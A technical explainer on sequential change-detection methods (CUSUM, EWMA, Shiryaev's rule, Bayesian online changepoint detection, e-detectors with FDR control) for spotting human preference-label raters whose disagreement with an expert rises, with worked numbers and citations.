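The Shewhart chart does well only against a collapse to pure guessing (50%), and even then it can't signal until the end of the week. Mousavi and Reynolds point out that a developer can avoid this wait by raising the alarm as soon as the number of disagreements in the batch reaches the limit. In this example, the nineteenth disagreement would come after about 39 checks on average, nearly as soon as the faster CUSUM's alarm. They add that people have rarely used this shortcut.

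Every CUSUM has a break-even rate, at which the upward and downward scores balance. For the chart tuned to 35%, it is

0.208 / (0.208 + 0.560) = 27%

If a rater's disagreement rate rises from 20% but stays below 27%, the average score is still negative, so the total does not rise steadily and an alarm depends on a chance run of disagreements. Such runs become more common as the rate rises, which is why the delay at 25% is 910 checks rather than 20,000, but that still takes 18 weeks. The chart tuned to 27% has a break-even rate of about 23%.

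### In what sense the CUSUM is optimal

Page did not prove that the CUSUM was the best possible rule. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, gave the first optimality result. He compared all rules whose ARL is at least some chosen value by their average delay in the worst case, meaning the least favourable moment for the change and the least favourable results before it. He proved that the CUSUM's worst-case delay approaches the best possible as the required ARL grows. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, then proved that the CUSUM is exactly optimal in this sense, not only in the limit. Ritov (1990), in *Decision Theoretic Optimality of the Cusum Procedure*, gave a second proof.

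For a CUSUM, the worst case is a change that occurs when W is zero, so the 99 checks calculated above are the worst-case average. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) describes Lorden's measure as somewhat pessimistic. The CUSUM is still optimal in the limit under a milder measure, which averages over the earlier results instead of assuming the worst ones.

Lorden also showed that a threshold equal to the logarithm of the required ARL is always high enough, as *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) recounts. In the running example, this gives h = ln 20,000 = 9.9, which is higher than necessary. The actual ARL would be several hundred thousand checks and the delay about 150.

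The exact result assumes that the checks are independent, that the developer knows the disagreement rate before and after the change, and that the rate changes in a single step. Preference labels can violate all three assumptions.

Disagreements may cluster if, for instance, a rater gets several items on the same contested topic in a row. Mousavi and Reynolds calculated the effect of such clustering at a 1% defect rate. A correlation of 0.05 between neighbouring items cut the ARL of a Shewhart chart by 42%, and that of two CUSUMs by 37% and 46%. At a correlation of 0.2, false alarms were four to six times as frequent as the designer intended. Their remedy is a CUSUM whose score also depends on the previous result. *Change, dependence, and discovery* describes a more general version by the statistician T. L. Lai, which is optimal in the limit if the scores use the correct probabilities given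 everything observed so far. A developer would have to estimate those probabilities, so it may be easier to space out the checks in the rater's work.

The disagreement rate after a change is also uncertain, since nobody knows how careless a rater will become. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) treats the case where the rates before and after the change could each lie anywhere in a range. The solution is an ordinary CUSUM designed for the two rates that are hardest to tell apart. For a rater, these are the highest disagreement rate the developer would accept and the lowest that would require action. Such a chart usually detects a change more slowly than one tuned to the true rates.

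### Estimating the baseline from few checks

The developer also has to estimate the rater's normal disagreement rate. With 100 checks and a true rate of 20%, the standard error is 4 percentage points. If a rater's true rate is 24%, the first 100 checks will contain 20 disagreements or fewer about one time in five, and the developer may set the baseline at 20%. The CUSUM tuned to 35% will then raise a false alarm after about 1,500 checks on average instead of 20,000, and the developer will probably question the rater within the year even though the rater has not changed. If the estimate is too high, real declines take longer to detect.

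The standard error shrinks slowly as checks accumulate. It is still 2.3 points after the 300 checks in a six-week contract, and reducing it to 1.3 points takes 1,000 checks, or 20 weeks.

Butt (2026), in *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud*, found a similar problem in the ratings that traders on Bitcoin-OTC, a Bitcoin trading platform, gave one another. Butt added simulated fraudsters to the network and measured how well each method separated them from honest traders by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Comparing each rating with the rater's own average scored 0.596, against 0.749 for the paper's main method, which used one standard for everyone. Only 45.7% of the raters had given three or more ratings, so most personal averages were based on too few ratings to be reliable. A rater with 50 checks a week would have a much more reliable average, but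 in the first weeks a developer might still do well to start from the average for all careful raters.

Another option is to keep updating the baseline as checks arrive. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) warns that small gradual changes may then escape detection, because the baseline moves with them. Franck and colleagues consider it more reasonable to test each new observation against a baseline that excludes it. This stops a bad result from shifting the baseline it is tested against, but does little to help detect a decline over months.

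### Slow drift and the EWMA

*CUSUM Control Charts*, the manual for the statistics program JMP, recommends CUSUMs for small shifts and gradual drift. Adding up evidence does help, but a CUSUM doesn't begin to trend upward until the disagreement rate passes the break-even rate. If the disagreement rate climbs steadily from 20% to 35% over 20 weeks, the CUSUM tuned to 35% has no upward trend until the rate passes 27%, which takes more than nine weeks and over 9,000 labels. With the chart tuned to 27%, the upward trend begins after about four and a half weeks. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (2021) extends the theory to processes that keep moving after the change, with Lorden's single step as a special case.

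An alternative is the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), a running disagreement rate that gives recent checks more weight:

Z = (1 − λ)Z + λX

Here X is 1 for a disagreement and 0 for an agreement, and the chart raises an alarm when Z passes a limit. A small λ averages over many checks, which helps detect small declines, while a large λ responds faster but fluctuates more. At λ = 0.02, a careful rater's Z varies around 20% with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the rater's disagreement rate jumps to 35%, Z moves halfway to the new rate in about 34 checks. Z is easier to explain to a rater than W because it is a recent disagreement rate.

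The choice between a CUSUM and a moving average may not matter much. In Butt's experiment, the CUSUM total alone scored 0.720 and the moving average alone 0.719. However, this score measures how well a method ranks traders, not how quickly it raises an alarm. The median trader had also received only two ratings, too few for the methods to differ much.

### Adjusting for item difficulty

All the charts so far would also raise an alarm if a careful rater received harder items. In the last section's example, a shift from clear pairs towards close calls raised a careful rater's disagreement rate from 20% to 35%. The CUSUM would raise an alarm after about 99 checks, just as it would if the rater had begun to guess.

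Steiner and colleagues solved the same problem for surgeons, whose patients differ greatly in risk. They used 6,994 heart operations from one UK centre, 461 of which ended in death within 30 days. From the first two years of data, they estimated each patient's risk of death before surgery, which ranged from 2.5% to 86%. They then replaced the fixed scores with ones that depend on this risk p. To detect a doubling of the odds of death, the scores are

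- after a death, ln(2 / (1 + p))
- after a survival, ln(1 / (1 + p))

The death of a low-risk patient adds 0.67 to the total and that of a high-risk patient only 0.26.

An ordinary CUSUM signalled that trainee surgeons were unusually good and that one experienced surgeon was getting worse. Both signals disappeared once the chart adjusted for patient risk, because the trainees had been given easier cases and the experienced surgeon harder ones. With an ARL of about 9,600 operations, the adjusted chart takes 215 operations on average to detect a doubling of the odds of death. A simpler chart that adds up actual minus predicted deaths takes 485.

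For preference labels, a developer can calculate the scores for each kind of item directly from the effort model. If the rater begins to guess on half the items, the disagreement rate rises from 10% to 30% on clear pairs, but only from 40% to 45% on close calls:

| Item | Careful | Guessing on half | Score for a disagreement | Score for an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pair | 10% | 30% | +1.10 | −0.25 |
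| Close call | 40% | 45% | +0.12 | −0.09 |

A careful rater's average score is negative on both kinds of item, so a harder mix no longer pushes the total up. The adjustment also speeds up detection. When two-thirds of the pairs are clear and the ARL is 20,000 checks, the average delay falls from 99 checks to about 61, because the chart gives the most weight to the items that reveal the most about care. After a guessing rater's first few careless labels, a clear pair provides on average about 30 times as much evidence as a close call. Careless work on hard items is therefore difficult to detect. If only one-sixth of the pairs are clear and the threshold stays the same, the delay is over 200 checks.

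These gains depend on a good estimate of each item's difficulty. Steiner and colleagues note that some risk factors depend on the surgeon's judgement, so a surgeon could overstate the risk and always appear to do better than predicted. Similarly, a rater could overstate difficulty by marking many pairs as close calls, and so appear to do better than predicted.

The difficulty estimate can also go out of date. Franck and colleagues generalise Steiner's chart to test whether predicted probabilities still match outcomes. They also vary the chart's limits with the difficulty of the items to keep the chance of a false alarm steady. In one test, they trained an image classifier to distinguish vehicles from animals without showing it any planes or birds. The chart raised no alarm over 8,000 familiar images, then raised one after 47 images of planes and birds. A difficulty estimate built on one model's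 answers could fail similarly when the developer switches to a new model.

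## Bayesian change-point methods for a single rater

A Bayesian method gives the probability that a rater has changed, which a CUSUM total does not, even a high one such as 5. The method also estimates when the change happened, but the developer must state in advance how often raters change.

### Shiryaev's rule

Albert Shiryaev solved the simplest version of the problem in work that *Quickest Change-Point Detection* (2013) dates to 1961, 1963 and 1978. He assumed that an unchanged rater has the same small chance of changing before every check, called the hazard rate, ρ. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of raters change in a quarter. At 50 checks a week, a quarter contains 650 checks, so the hazard rate is about 1 in 65,000.

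Shiryaev's rule tracks the odds O that the rater has already changed. They start at zero, and after each check they become

O_new = L × (O_old + ρ) / (1 − ρ)

L is the probability of the result after the change divided by its probability before the change. In the running example, where disagreement with the expert rises from 20% to 35%, L is 0.35/0.20 = 1.75 for a disagreement and 0.65/0.80 = 0.81 for an agreement. The CUSUM's scores are the logarithms of these two ratios.

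If the first check is an agreement, the odds of a change become about 1 in 80,000. The ten checks in the last section's CUSUM table, which include four disagreements, raise the odds to 22 in 65,000, or a probability of 0.03%. A few bad results are very weak evidence of a change when changes are this rare.

The rule raises an alarm when the probability reaches a threshold. Shiryaev proved that no other rule with the same chance of a false alarm has a shorter average delay, if the checks are independent and the developer knows the hazard and both disagreement rates. Halme and Koivunen (2026) explain in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* that a threshold of 95% keeps the chance that the alarm comes before the change at 5% or less.

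A change becomes more likely than not once the evidence outweighs odds of 65,000 to 1 against it, which means the logarithm of the evidence must exceed ln 65,000, or 11.1. After the rise to 35%, each check adds 0.061 to this logarithm on average. Summing the evidence over every possible change date, instead of testing only one, adds about 4.2 more. The average delay is therefore about (11.1 − 4.2) / 0.061, or 113 checks. This takes a little over two weeks, during which the developer accepts about 2,260 labels. If the rater changes just as monitoring begins, the delay is nearer 130 checks.

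Now suppose the developer sets the hazard ten times too high, at 1 in 6,500. This saves ln 10 / 0.061, or about 38 checks:

| Assumed hazard | Checks until a change is more likely than not | Checks until it is 95% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 650,000 | 151 | 199 |
| 1 in 65,000 | 113 | 161 |
| 1 in 6,500 | 75 | 123 |

The inflated hazard shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. With a 50% threshold, an unchanged rater triggers a false alarm about once every 80,000 checks at the correct hazard and about once every 8,000 at the inflated one. If 1% of raters change each quarter, nearly nine in ten alarms at the inflated hazard will be false, even though the developer will see a probability above 50% for each one.

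The rule also has a version without a prior, called the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure. As the hazard shrinks towards zero, the odds divided by the hazard approach a quantity R, which starts at zero and becomes L × (1 + R) after each check. The procedure adds up the evidence over all possible change dates, whereas the CUSUM uses only the date with the most evidence. *On Optimality Properties of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2007) proves that, among rules with at least a given ARL, the procedure has the smallest total delay over all possible change dates.

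Halme and Koivunen compared these methods in a simulation, setting each to an ARL of 1,000. The CUSUM had the shortest worst-case delay, which occurs when the change comes at the start. For later changes, Shiryaev's rule and Shiryaev-Roberts were often faster. In the running example, a CUSUM with an ARL of 80,000 would take about 114 checks to detect a change at a random moment, compared with 113 for Shiryaev's rule, so speed is a poor reason to choose the Bayesian method over a CUSUM.

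### When the new disagreement rate is unknown

Shiryaev's rule requires knowing in advance how careless the rater will become. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) removes this requirement. Its algorithm divides the record into runs, which are stretches of checks with no change, and estimates the length of the current run. A run length of 300 means the last change came 300 checks ago. The hazard is the chance that a run ends at any given check, so a constant hazard of 1 in 1,000 implies runs of 1,000 checks on average.

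For every possible run length, the algorithm predicts the next result from that run's checks alone. For results that are either agreement or disagreement, the usual choice is a Beta prior, which works like a stock of imaginary checks. If the prior contains a disagreements and b agreements, and the run so far has d disagreements in n checks, then

P(next check is a disagreement) = (a + d) / (a + b + n)

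When the next result arrives, the algorithm makes two calculations:

- **Growth:** for each run length, multiply its probability by the probability it gave to the new result, then by 1 − hazard. The run is now one check longer.
- **Reset:** add up the same products for all run lengths, but multiply by the hazard. This is the probability that a new run starts with the next check.

It then divides everything by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

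The five updates below use an unrealistically high hazard of 1 in 100 to keep the numbers readable. The old run is so long that its predicted disagreement rate stays at 20%. A new run starts with one imaginary disagreement and one imaginary agreement, so its first prediction is 50%. Before check 1, the old run has a probability of 99%.

| Check | Result | Old run continues | New run from check 1 | From check 2 | From check 3 | From check 4 | From check 5 |
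|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disagree | 96.6% | 2.4% | | | | |
| 2 | Disagree | 89.2% | 7.5% | 2.3% | | | |
| 3 | Agree | 94.8% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 0.7% | | |
| 4 | Disagree | 86.5% | 6.8% | 2.3% | 1.0% | 2.3% | |
| 5 | Disagree | 66.4% | 17.5% | 5.4% | 1.9% | 5.8% | 1.9% |

The remaining 1% in each row is the chance that a new run starts with the next check.

At check 2, the old run had a probability of 96.6% and gave a disagreement a probability of 0.20, for a product of 0.193. The run from check 1 had a probability of 2.4% and already included one disagreement, so it gave another a probability of 2/3, for a product of 0.016. A run starting at check 2 had a probability of 1% and gave a disagreement a probability of 1/2, for a product of 0.005. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.214, and multiplying by 0.99 gives updated probabilities of 89.2%, 7.5% and 2.3%.

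After four disagreements in five checks, the best explanation is still that the old run has continued. With a hazard of 1 in 65,000, the probability of a change after the same five results would be only about 0.07%.

With a constant hazard of 1%, the reset step always assigns a probability of 1% to a run length of zero, whatever the results, because the algorithm scores each new result before the new run begins. An alarm based on this probability therefore can't detect a change in the rater. An alarm can instead use the total probability of all runs that began after some earlier date, such as the end of the rater's training.

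Not knowing the new rate slows detection. In the running example, a prior that treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely adds roughly 30 checks to the 113. Much of that prior covers rates that a declining rater is unlikely to have. Restricting the prior to rates between 20% and 50% reduces the extra delay to around 10 checks and also stops the algorithm from raising an alarm when a rater improves.

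Unlike Shiryaev's rule, which assumes a single permanent change, the algorithm allows any number of changes, so it could follow a rater who lapses and later recovers, if the lapse covers enough checks. Slow drift is more of a problem because the old run's estimate includes every check since the last change. A gradual decline therefore lowers the estimate too, as it does for a chart with a moving baseline.

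### Dating the change

An alarm after 113 checks leaves the developer with about 2,260 suspect labels. Discarding all the rater's labels would waste the good ones made before the change. The developer can instead use the run-length probabilities to decide which labels to recheck first. In the five-check example, more than half of the probability of a change by check 5 falls on check 1, so a developer who suspected a change would start there.

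A CUSUM also gives the most likely start of the change, which is the first check after the total was last zero. It doesn't show how uncertain this estimate is, and the uncertainty is large. In the running example, a standard approximation gives a 90% interval of about 65 checks on either side of the estimate, or about 1,300 labels each way with one label in 20 checked. A cautious developer would recheck the 2,260 labels since the estimated start, then work backwards through the 1,300 before it.

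The developer can narrow the interval by sending the expert old labels that nobody has checked. If the expert inspects one label in five across the doubtful 2,600, the interval shrinks to about 325 labels each way. This takes about 390 extra checks, nearly eight weeks' worth at the normal rate. Having another rater redo the doubtful labels may be cheaper.

The estimated change dates make sense only if the rater changed suddenly. If the rater's disagreement rate rose steadily over 20 weeks, the algorithm may still report a most likely date, but good and bad labels will lie on both sides of it.

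### Tracking gradual changes in accuracy

Some models estimate the rater's accuracy continuously instead of looking for a change-point. In *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy*, Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider (2010) did this with a particle filter, which keeps many guesses of an annotator's current accuracy, moves each one slightly at random, and gives more weight to those that fit the latest labels. Their system also used the estimates to decide which annotators to ask next. They report that it tracked true accuracy "quite well" without gold labels, and beat a baseline that asked everyone and took the majority vote.

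Jung, Park and Lease (2014), in *Predicting Next Label Quality*, point out that Donmez and colleagues tested the method only in simulation. The simulated accuracy followed a random walk, in which each value is the last one plus a small random step. Jung and colleagues considered this inconsistent with real records, in which one worker's errors became more frequent over time and another's became less frequent. They proposed a more flexible model:

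x_t = c + φx_{t−1} + random noise

A larger x means a higher chance of a correct label. The number c raises or lowers accuracy. A φ near 1 produces long streaks of right or wrong answers, while a negative φ makes right and wrong answers alternate. With c = 0 and φ = 1, the model reduces to the random walk.

Jung and colleagues tested a model that predicts whether a worker's next label will be correct, using judgements of whether web pages were relevant to a search. They describe 63 workers with an average of 163 labels each, although they give 73 workers in their results. The model learned from each worker's first 10 results, then predicted the correctness of each subsequent label in turn. On a measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes, it did better than the worker's average accuracy to date for all but 7 workers. When it could decline to predict uncertain cases, its accuracy rose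 from 65% to 82%, while the simple average did not improve.

That is good evidence that crowd workers' errors are not independent over time, but weaker evidence that the model is useful for monitoring. An average over the whole record is an easy baseline to beat because it responds more slowly as the record grows. An average of recent results would have been a harder test. Predicting the next label is also a different task from detecting a lasting decline. When φ is between −1 and 1, the model's predicted accuracy returns to a fixed long-run level, so the model would at first treat a permanent decline as temporary.

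The model also requires data on whether earlier labels were correct. In a follow-up, *Modeling Temporal Crowd Work Quality with Limited Supervision*, Jung and Lease explored using a few gold labels, either only at the start or at regular intervals.

*Dynamic Bayesian Combination of Multiple Imperfect Classifiers* (Simpson, Roberts and colleagues, 2012) has the longest individual records. They come from volunteers on Galaxy Zoo Supernovae, a project in which the public looks for exploding stars in telescope images. The paper's model estimates how often a volunteer gives each possible score to real supernovae and to other objects, and lets these rates follow a random walk. The paper plots four volunteers, each with more than 20,000 classifications. One drifted a little early on, and another drifted for longer. The third changed sharply and then returned to about the same point, and the fourth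 changed suddenly and did not change back.

A monitor may therefore encounter both kinds of change. But Simpson and colleagues caution that small fluctuations may come from the items, and that even a sustained change may reflect the information shown to volunteers. Their method also used later answers to revise earlier estimates, through a backward pass over the data, so changes that look clear in such a plot would have been harder to see at the time.

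The step size of a random walk is a setting similar to the hazard. With a fixed step size and a long record, the estimate behaves much like the EWMA from the last section, and a larger step size has the same effect as a larger λ. A developer who wants an alarm still has to choose its limit.

Tracking is more natural when the developer wants to decide who should judge the next item. Mou and colleagues trained a neural network to choose between a human and an image classifier, using the human's recent record. They tested it by replaying real answers from three crowd workers whose accuracy had drifted. The network's choices raised overall accuracy by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points over a system that ignored time, although the last gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

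Most of this gain came from training the network on the same accuracy curves in advance. In simulations, hiding the worker's recent results reduced performance by at most 0.36 points. Recent results mattered more when the worker lapsed unexpectedly, but still added no more than 0.58 points for the worker whose accuracy fell most sharply. A developer rarely knows when a rater will lapse, so these smaller figures are a better guide than the full gain. Mou and colleagues note that a system cannot detect a worker's recovery after it stops sending them items.

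### Borrowing strength from other raters

A rater's normal disagreement rate is hard to estimate from a few weeks of checks. A hierarchical prior helps by treating each rater's rate as a draw from the distribution of rates across the team. The team's data determine the prior, and the rater's own checks then update it.

Suppose careful raters' true disagreement rates average 20%, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. A Beta prior with 12 imaginary disagreements and 48 imaginary agreements describes this range well. If a new rater has 15 disagreements in the first 50 checks, the raw rate is 30%, but the estimate is

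(12 + 15) / (60 + 50) = 24.5%

If the rater is still at 30% after 300 checks, the estimate rises to 28.3%, because the prior matters less as the rater's record grows. Simpson and colleagues used imaginary counts in the same way for volunteers who had classified few objects.

The spread of true rates across the team determines how much weight the prior gets. If true rates varied by only 2 points instead of 5, the prior would carry as much weight as about 400 checks rather than 60. The developer cannot read this spread directly from the raters' observed rates, because with 50 checks each, chance alone would make those rates vary by nearly 6 points even if every rater had the same true rate.

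Pooling is unfair to unusual raters. A careful rater with minority tastes may disagree with the expert 32% of the time from the first day. The prior pulls the estimate of their normal disagreement rate towards 20%, so their ordinary work can look like a decline. A separate prior for each language or task type would help if those differences explain much of the variation between raters, but it would not help a rater whose tastes are unusual within their group.

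### Who knows the hazard?

The obvious objection to these methods is that nobody has measured the hazard well, and people often choose it for convenience. Adams and MacKay fixed the average run length at 250 for measurements from a well and for daily stock returns, and at 1,000 weeks for coal-mining disasters. *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) treats the hazard simply as a way to adjust sensitivity. *BLAST* (2025), which looks for changes in streams of images, recommends setting the hazard carefully from prior knowledge and suggests a constant hazard when there is no such knowledge. *Predictive change point detection for heterogeneous data* (2023) adds that accurate prediction becomes hard when the hazard is very small, as it would be for raters.

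A Bayesian can reply that anyone who uses a CUSUM makes the same judgement without stating it. The last section's CUSUM had an ARL of 20,000 checks. If raters change once in 65,000 checks, it raises more than three false alarms for every real change, so only about 24% of its alarms are right. A developer who expects most of the alarms to be right is assuming a hazard above 1 in 20,000 checks, which is about 3% of raters changing per quarter.

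The timing of a Bayesian alarm is fairly robust to a bad guess at the hazard, but the reported probability of a change is not. If the method reports "50% likely to have changed" and the assumed hazard is ten times too high, the correct figure is about 9%. The same mistake shifts the alarm by only 38 checks. The 50% looks like a measurement even though it depends on the assumed hazard. A CUSUM avoids this problem because its total is not a probability and its ARL does not depend on how often raters change. A developer who might question or dismiss a rater could look at the probability under several hazards before acting.

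Measuring the hazard takes many raters. If the hazard is 1% a quarter, a single rater changes about once in 25 years. If a developer watches 100 raters for one quarter and sees no changes, the true hazard could still plausibly be as high as 3% a quarter. Following 1,000 raters for a year would yield about 40 changes, enough for a usable estimate, but only if someone confirmed which alarms were real.

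## Base rates and false alarms across many raters

If the CUSUM described earlier has an ARL of 20,000 checks and each rater is checked 50 times a week, a developer who monitors one rater will wait nearly eight years on average for a false alarm. With 1,000 raters, the developer will get one about every three days.

### The share of alarms that are right

A team of 1,000 raters produces 50,000 checks a week, and therefore 50,000 / 20,000 = 2.5 false alarms. If 1% of raters decline each quarter, ten decline every 13 weeks, or about 0.77 a week. If the charts detect every one of these declines, the alarm precision is

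0.77 / (0.77 + 2.5) = 24%

The size of the team does not affect this share. Each rater has 650 checks a quarter, so at a base rate of b per quarter

precision = b / (b + 650/ARL)

With 1,000 raters, the developer has to investigate about 130 false alarms and 40 real ones a year. An alarm is just as likely to be false when there is only one rater, but alarms are then so rare that nobody notices the problem.

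Raising the threshold until the ARL is ten times longer, at 200,000 checks, cuts the false alarms to about one a month and lifts precision to 75%. For a rise in disagreement from 20% to 35%, the extra delay is ln 10 / 0.061, or about 38 checks, as in the last section, during which the developer accepts about 760 more labels from each declining rater.

The table gives the precision at other base rates, with the average delay in the last row.

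| Raters declining per quarter | ARL 20,000 | ARL 200,000 | ARL 2,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 24% | 75% |
| 1% | 24% | 75% | 97% |
| 5% | 61% | 94% | 99% |
| Delay in checks | 99 | 137 | 175 |

Halme and Koivunen give the shortest achievable delay for long ARLs as about ln(ARL) / I, where I is the average evidence each check provides after the change (the Kullback-Leibler divergence). In the running example, I is 0.061.

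These figures are optimistic, partly because they assume large declines. If disagreement rises only to 27%, I is about 0.014, and a tenfold increase in the ARL delays the alarm by about 160 checks, or more than three weeks. Many raters with such small declines would finish a six-week contract before the alarm, and a decline that raises no alarm doesn't improve precision.

The calculation also assumes that the developer knows every rater's normal disagreement rate. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 raters are careful people who disagree with the expert 24% of the time, but their charts are set for 20%. At the original threshold, each has a false alarm about every 1,500 checks. Together they produce 3.3 false alarms a week, more than the other 900 raters combined. Raising the threshold enough to multiply the other raters' ARL by ten only triples theirs, so precision rises to about 36% instead of 75%.

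Finally, alarms can come in bursts that the weekly average does not include. If harder items reach the whole team at once, dozens of charts may raise an alarm in the same week.

### Why a finite ARL rules out a low false discovery rate

A developer who does not know the base rate cannot calculate the precision, and may want a guarantee that holds whatever the base rate is. The usual choice is a limit on the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of detections that are false. The share counts as zero if a method reports no raters. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2026) proves that no method with a finite ARL can offer such a limit, because the worst-case FDR of any such method is one, meaning that every detection is false.

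Suppose no rater's performance ever declines. If the ARL is finite, some chart will eventually raise an alarm. A developer who waits for that alarm and reports whoever triggered it will be wrong about every rater named. A longer ARL delays the report but doesn't make it more accurate.

This is consistent with the precision of 75%, which is a long-run average at a base rate of 1%. The theorem applies to every base rate, including zero, and to every way of deciding when to report.

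Dandapanthula and Ramdas therefore propose a weaker guarantee, which they call error over patience. It divides the FDR at the time of the report by the expected length of monitoring up to then, and takes the highest value over all patterns of change and all reporting rules. If the error over patience is at most α, then

FDR ≤ α × expected monitoring time

On a six-week contract with 300 checks per rater, a developer who wants an FDR of at most 10% sets α = 0.10 / 300, or 1/3,000. The FDR then stays within that limit no matter when in the six weeks the developer reports, whether at the first alarm, at the fifth or when the money runs out.

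### E-detectors and a shared threshold

To achieve this, the developer needs an e-detector for each rater, which is a running measure of evidence whose expected value for an unchanged rater is at most the expected number of checks so far, no matter when the developer decides to stop. The Shiryaev-Roberts quantity R from the last section is an example. Each check turns R into L × (1 + R), and L averages 1 for an unchanged rater, so R grows by 1 per check on average. After 300 checks of an unchanged rater, R averages 300, and the chance that it is 30,000 or more is at most 1%.

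The next step adapts a method that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995. With K raters, the developer sorts the e-detectors from highest to lowest, finds the largest r for which the r-th highest is at least K/(αr), and reports the top r raters. With 1,000 raters and α = 1/3,000, K/α is 3 million. Suppose that these are the five highest values and that all the others are below 3,000:

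| Rank r | E-detector | Required (3,000,000 / r) | High enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,400,000 | 3,000,000 | No |
| 2 | 1,700,000 | 1,500,000 | Yes |
| 3 | 1,100,000 | 1,000,000 | Yes |
| 4 | 500,000 | 750,000 | No |
| 5 | 90,000 | 600,000 | No |

The largest rank that qualifies is 3, so the developer reports the top three raters. The evidence against each of them was too weak to report that rater alone. Weaker evidence against each rater is acceptable in a longer list because one mistake makes up a smaller share of the list.

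The guarantee follows from the threshold. In a report that names r raters, each falsely named rater adds 1/r to the false share. A named rater's e-detector is at least K/(αr), so 1/r is at most α/K times that e-detector. While a rater is unchanged, their e-detector averages no more than the monitoring time, so summing over all K raters shows that the average false share is at most α × monitoring time. The raters need not be independent, but the bound on each e-detector's average must still hold when the developer also uses the other raters' checks to decide when to stop.

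The guarantee delays detection. When only one rater declines, that rater's statistic has to reach 3 million, which takes about 175 checks in the running example, or three and a half of the six weeks. At a base rate of 1%, about 98% of such alarms would be right, so most of the extra delay is needed only for base rates far below 1%. The guarantee also covers only the list of raters under suspicion at the time of the report. Dandapanthula and Ramdas note that extending it to permanent removals would mean accounting for the errors that build up over successive decisions.

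One way around the theorem is to give up the finite ARL. Dandapanthula and Ramdas describe a version that limits the FDR at any stopping time by giving less weight to later change dates. In their example, a change at check 650 gets about 1/423,000 of the total weight, so late declines take longer to detect. This version would therefore suit raters on short contracts better than a permanent team.

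### Weekly reviews and Bayesian rules

A developer who reviews the charts every Friday can instead use the method in *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate* (Gandy and Lau, 2012), which controls the FDR at any time fixed in advance. For each rater, the developer calculates a p-value, which is the chance that a careful rater's CUSUM would be at least as high after the same number of checks. The developer then applies the original Benjamini-Hochberg method, which flags the i raters with the smallest p-values, where i is the largest number for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most i × q/K. The FDR at that review is then at most q, if the raters are independent and the developer knows how often careful raters disagree with the expert.

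Gandy and Lau's chart also keeps running after an alarm, and a ceiling limits its total. In their illustration, the process goes wrong from time 20 to time 60, and the chart signals from 33 to 66. Without the ceiling, it signals until 86. The chart would suit monitoring a rater who lapses and recovers, since the developer could see when to start trusting the labels again.

The guarantee has a weakness, because it applies to each review separately. If no rater gets worse, a 5% limit still allows a 5% chance of a false report every Friday, and over 13 Fridays the chance of at least one could reach 65%. The FDR is much higher for a developer who watches the charts continuously and acts on the first alarm. Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated 100 streams for 400 time steps in which nothing changed. Gandy and Lau's method had an FDR of about the guaranteed 5% at three fixed times, but 91% at its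 first report.

The table shows more results from these simulations. Every method had a 5% target, and in the last two columns half of the streams changed at step 101.

| Method | FDR of first report, no changes | FDR of first report, 50 changes | Changed streams in first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-detectors with shared threshold | 2.7% | 0.3% | 2.1 |
| Gandy and Lau | 90.6% | 62.0% | 1.2 |
| Gandy and Lau, target divided by 400 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1.8 |
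| Bayesian, strict | 2.9% | 0.9% | 2.0 |
| Bayesian, lenient | 94.9% | 69.5% | 0.4 |

Dividing the target by the number of time steps makes Gandy and Lau's method safe at the first alarm, but slower. With 50 changes, its first report came an average of 38 or 39 steps after the change, compared with about 29 for the e-detectors.

The two Bayesian methods differ in how much they rely on the prior, under which half the streams were expected to change, typically within the first hundred steps or so. The lenient method reports a stream on its own once it is 95% likely to have changed, while the strict one requires 99.95%. When no stream changed, the prior was badly wrong and nearly all of the lenient method's reports were false. But when Dandapanthula and Ramdas drew the changes from the prior, the lenient method kept its FDR below 5% and reported changes much sooner than the other methods.

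Halme and Koivunen note that, in the Bayesian approach, a single threshold on every rater's probability of change is enough to limit the FDR for any number of raters, provided that the prior is right. But if the hazard is ten times too high, as in the last section's example, about a third of the alarms at a 95% threshold are false. A developer with good records of past declines should probably use the Bayesian method. Otherwise, the choice is between e-detectors, which allow action at any time, and Gandy and Lau's method, which is faster but needs a fixed schedule.

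### Charts for a whole vendor

All of these methods monitor raters individually, which makes a small shift shared by a vendor's whole team very hard to detect. If disagreement rises from 20% to 22%, even a CUSUM tuned to that change needs about 2,000 checks of one rater to detect it, which takes most of a year. But a vendor with 200 raters produces 10,000 checks a week. If those checks were independent, the weekly average would have a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, and a rise of two points would stand out immediately.

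The checks are unlikely to be independent, because raters at one vendor share instructions, schedules and items. When n raters have a correlation of ρ with one another, the variance of their average is larger by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (n − 1)ρ

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that the design effect is 20.9 for groups of n = 200 raters with a within-group correlation of ρ = 0.1. At that level, 1,000 raters in five such groups provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. They chose ρ = 0.1 as an illustration, and nobody has measured the correlation directly among preference raters.

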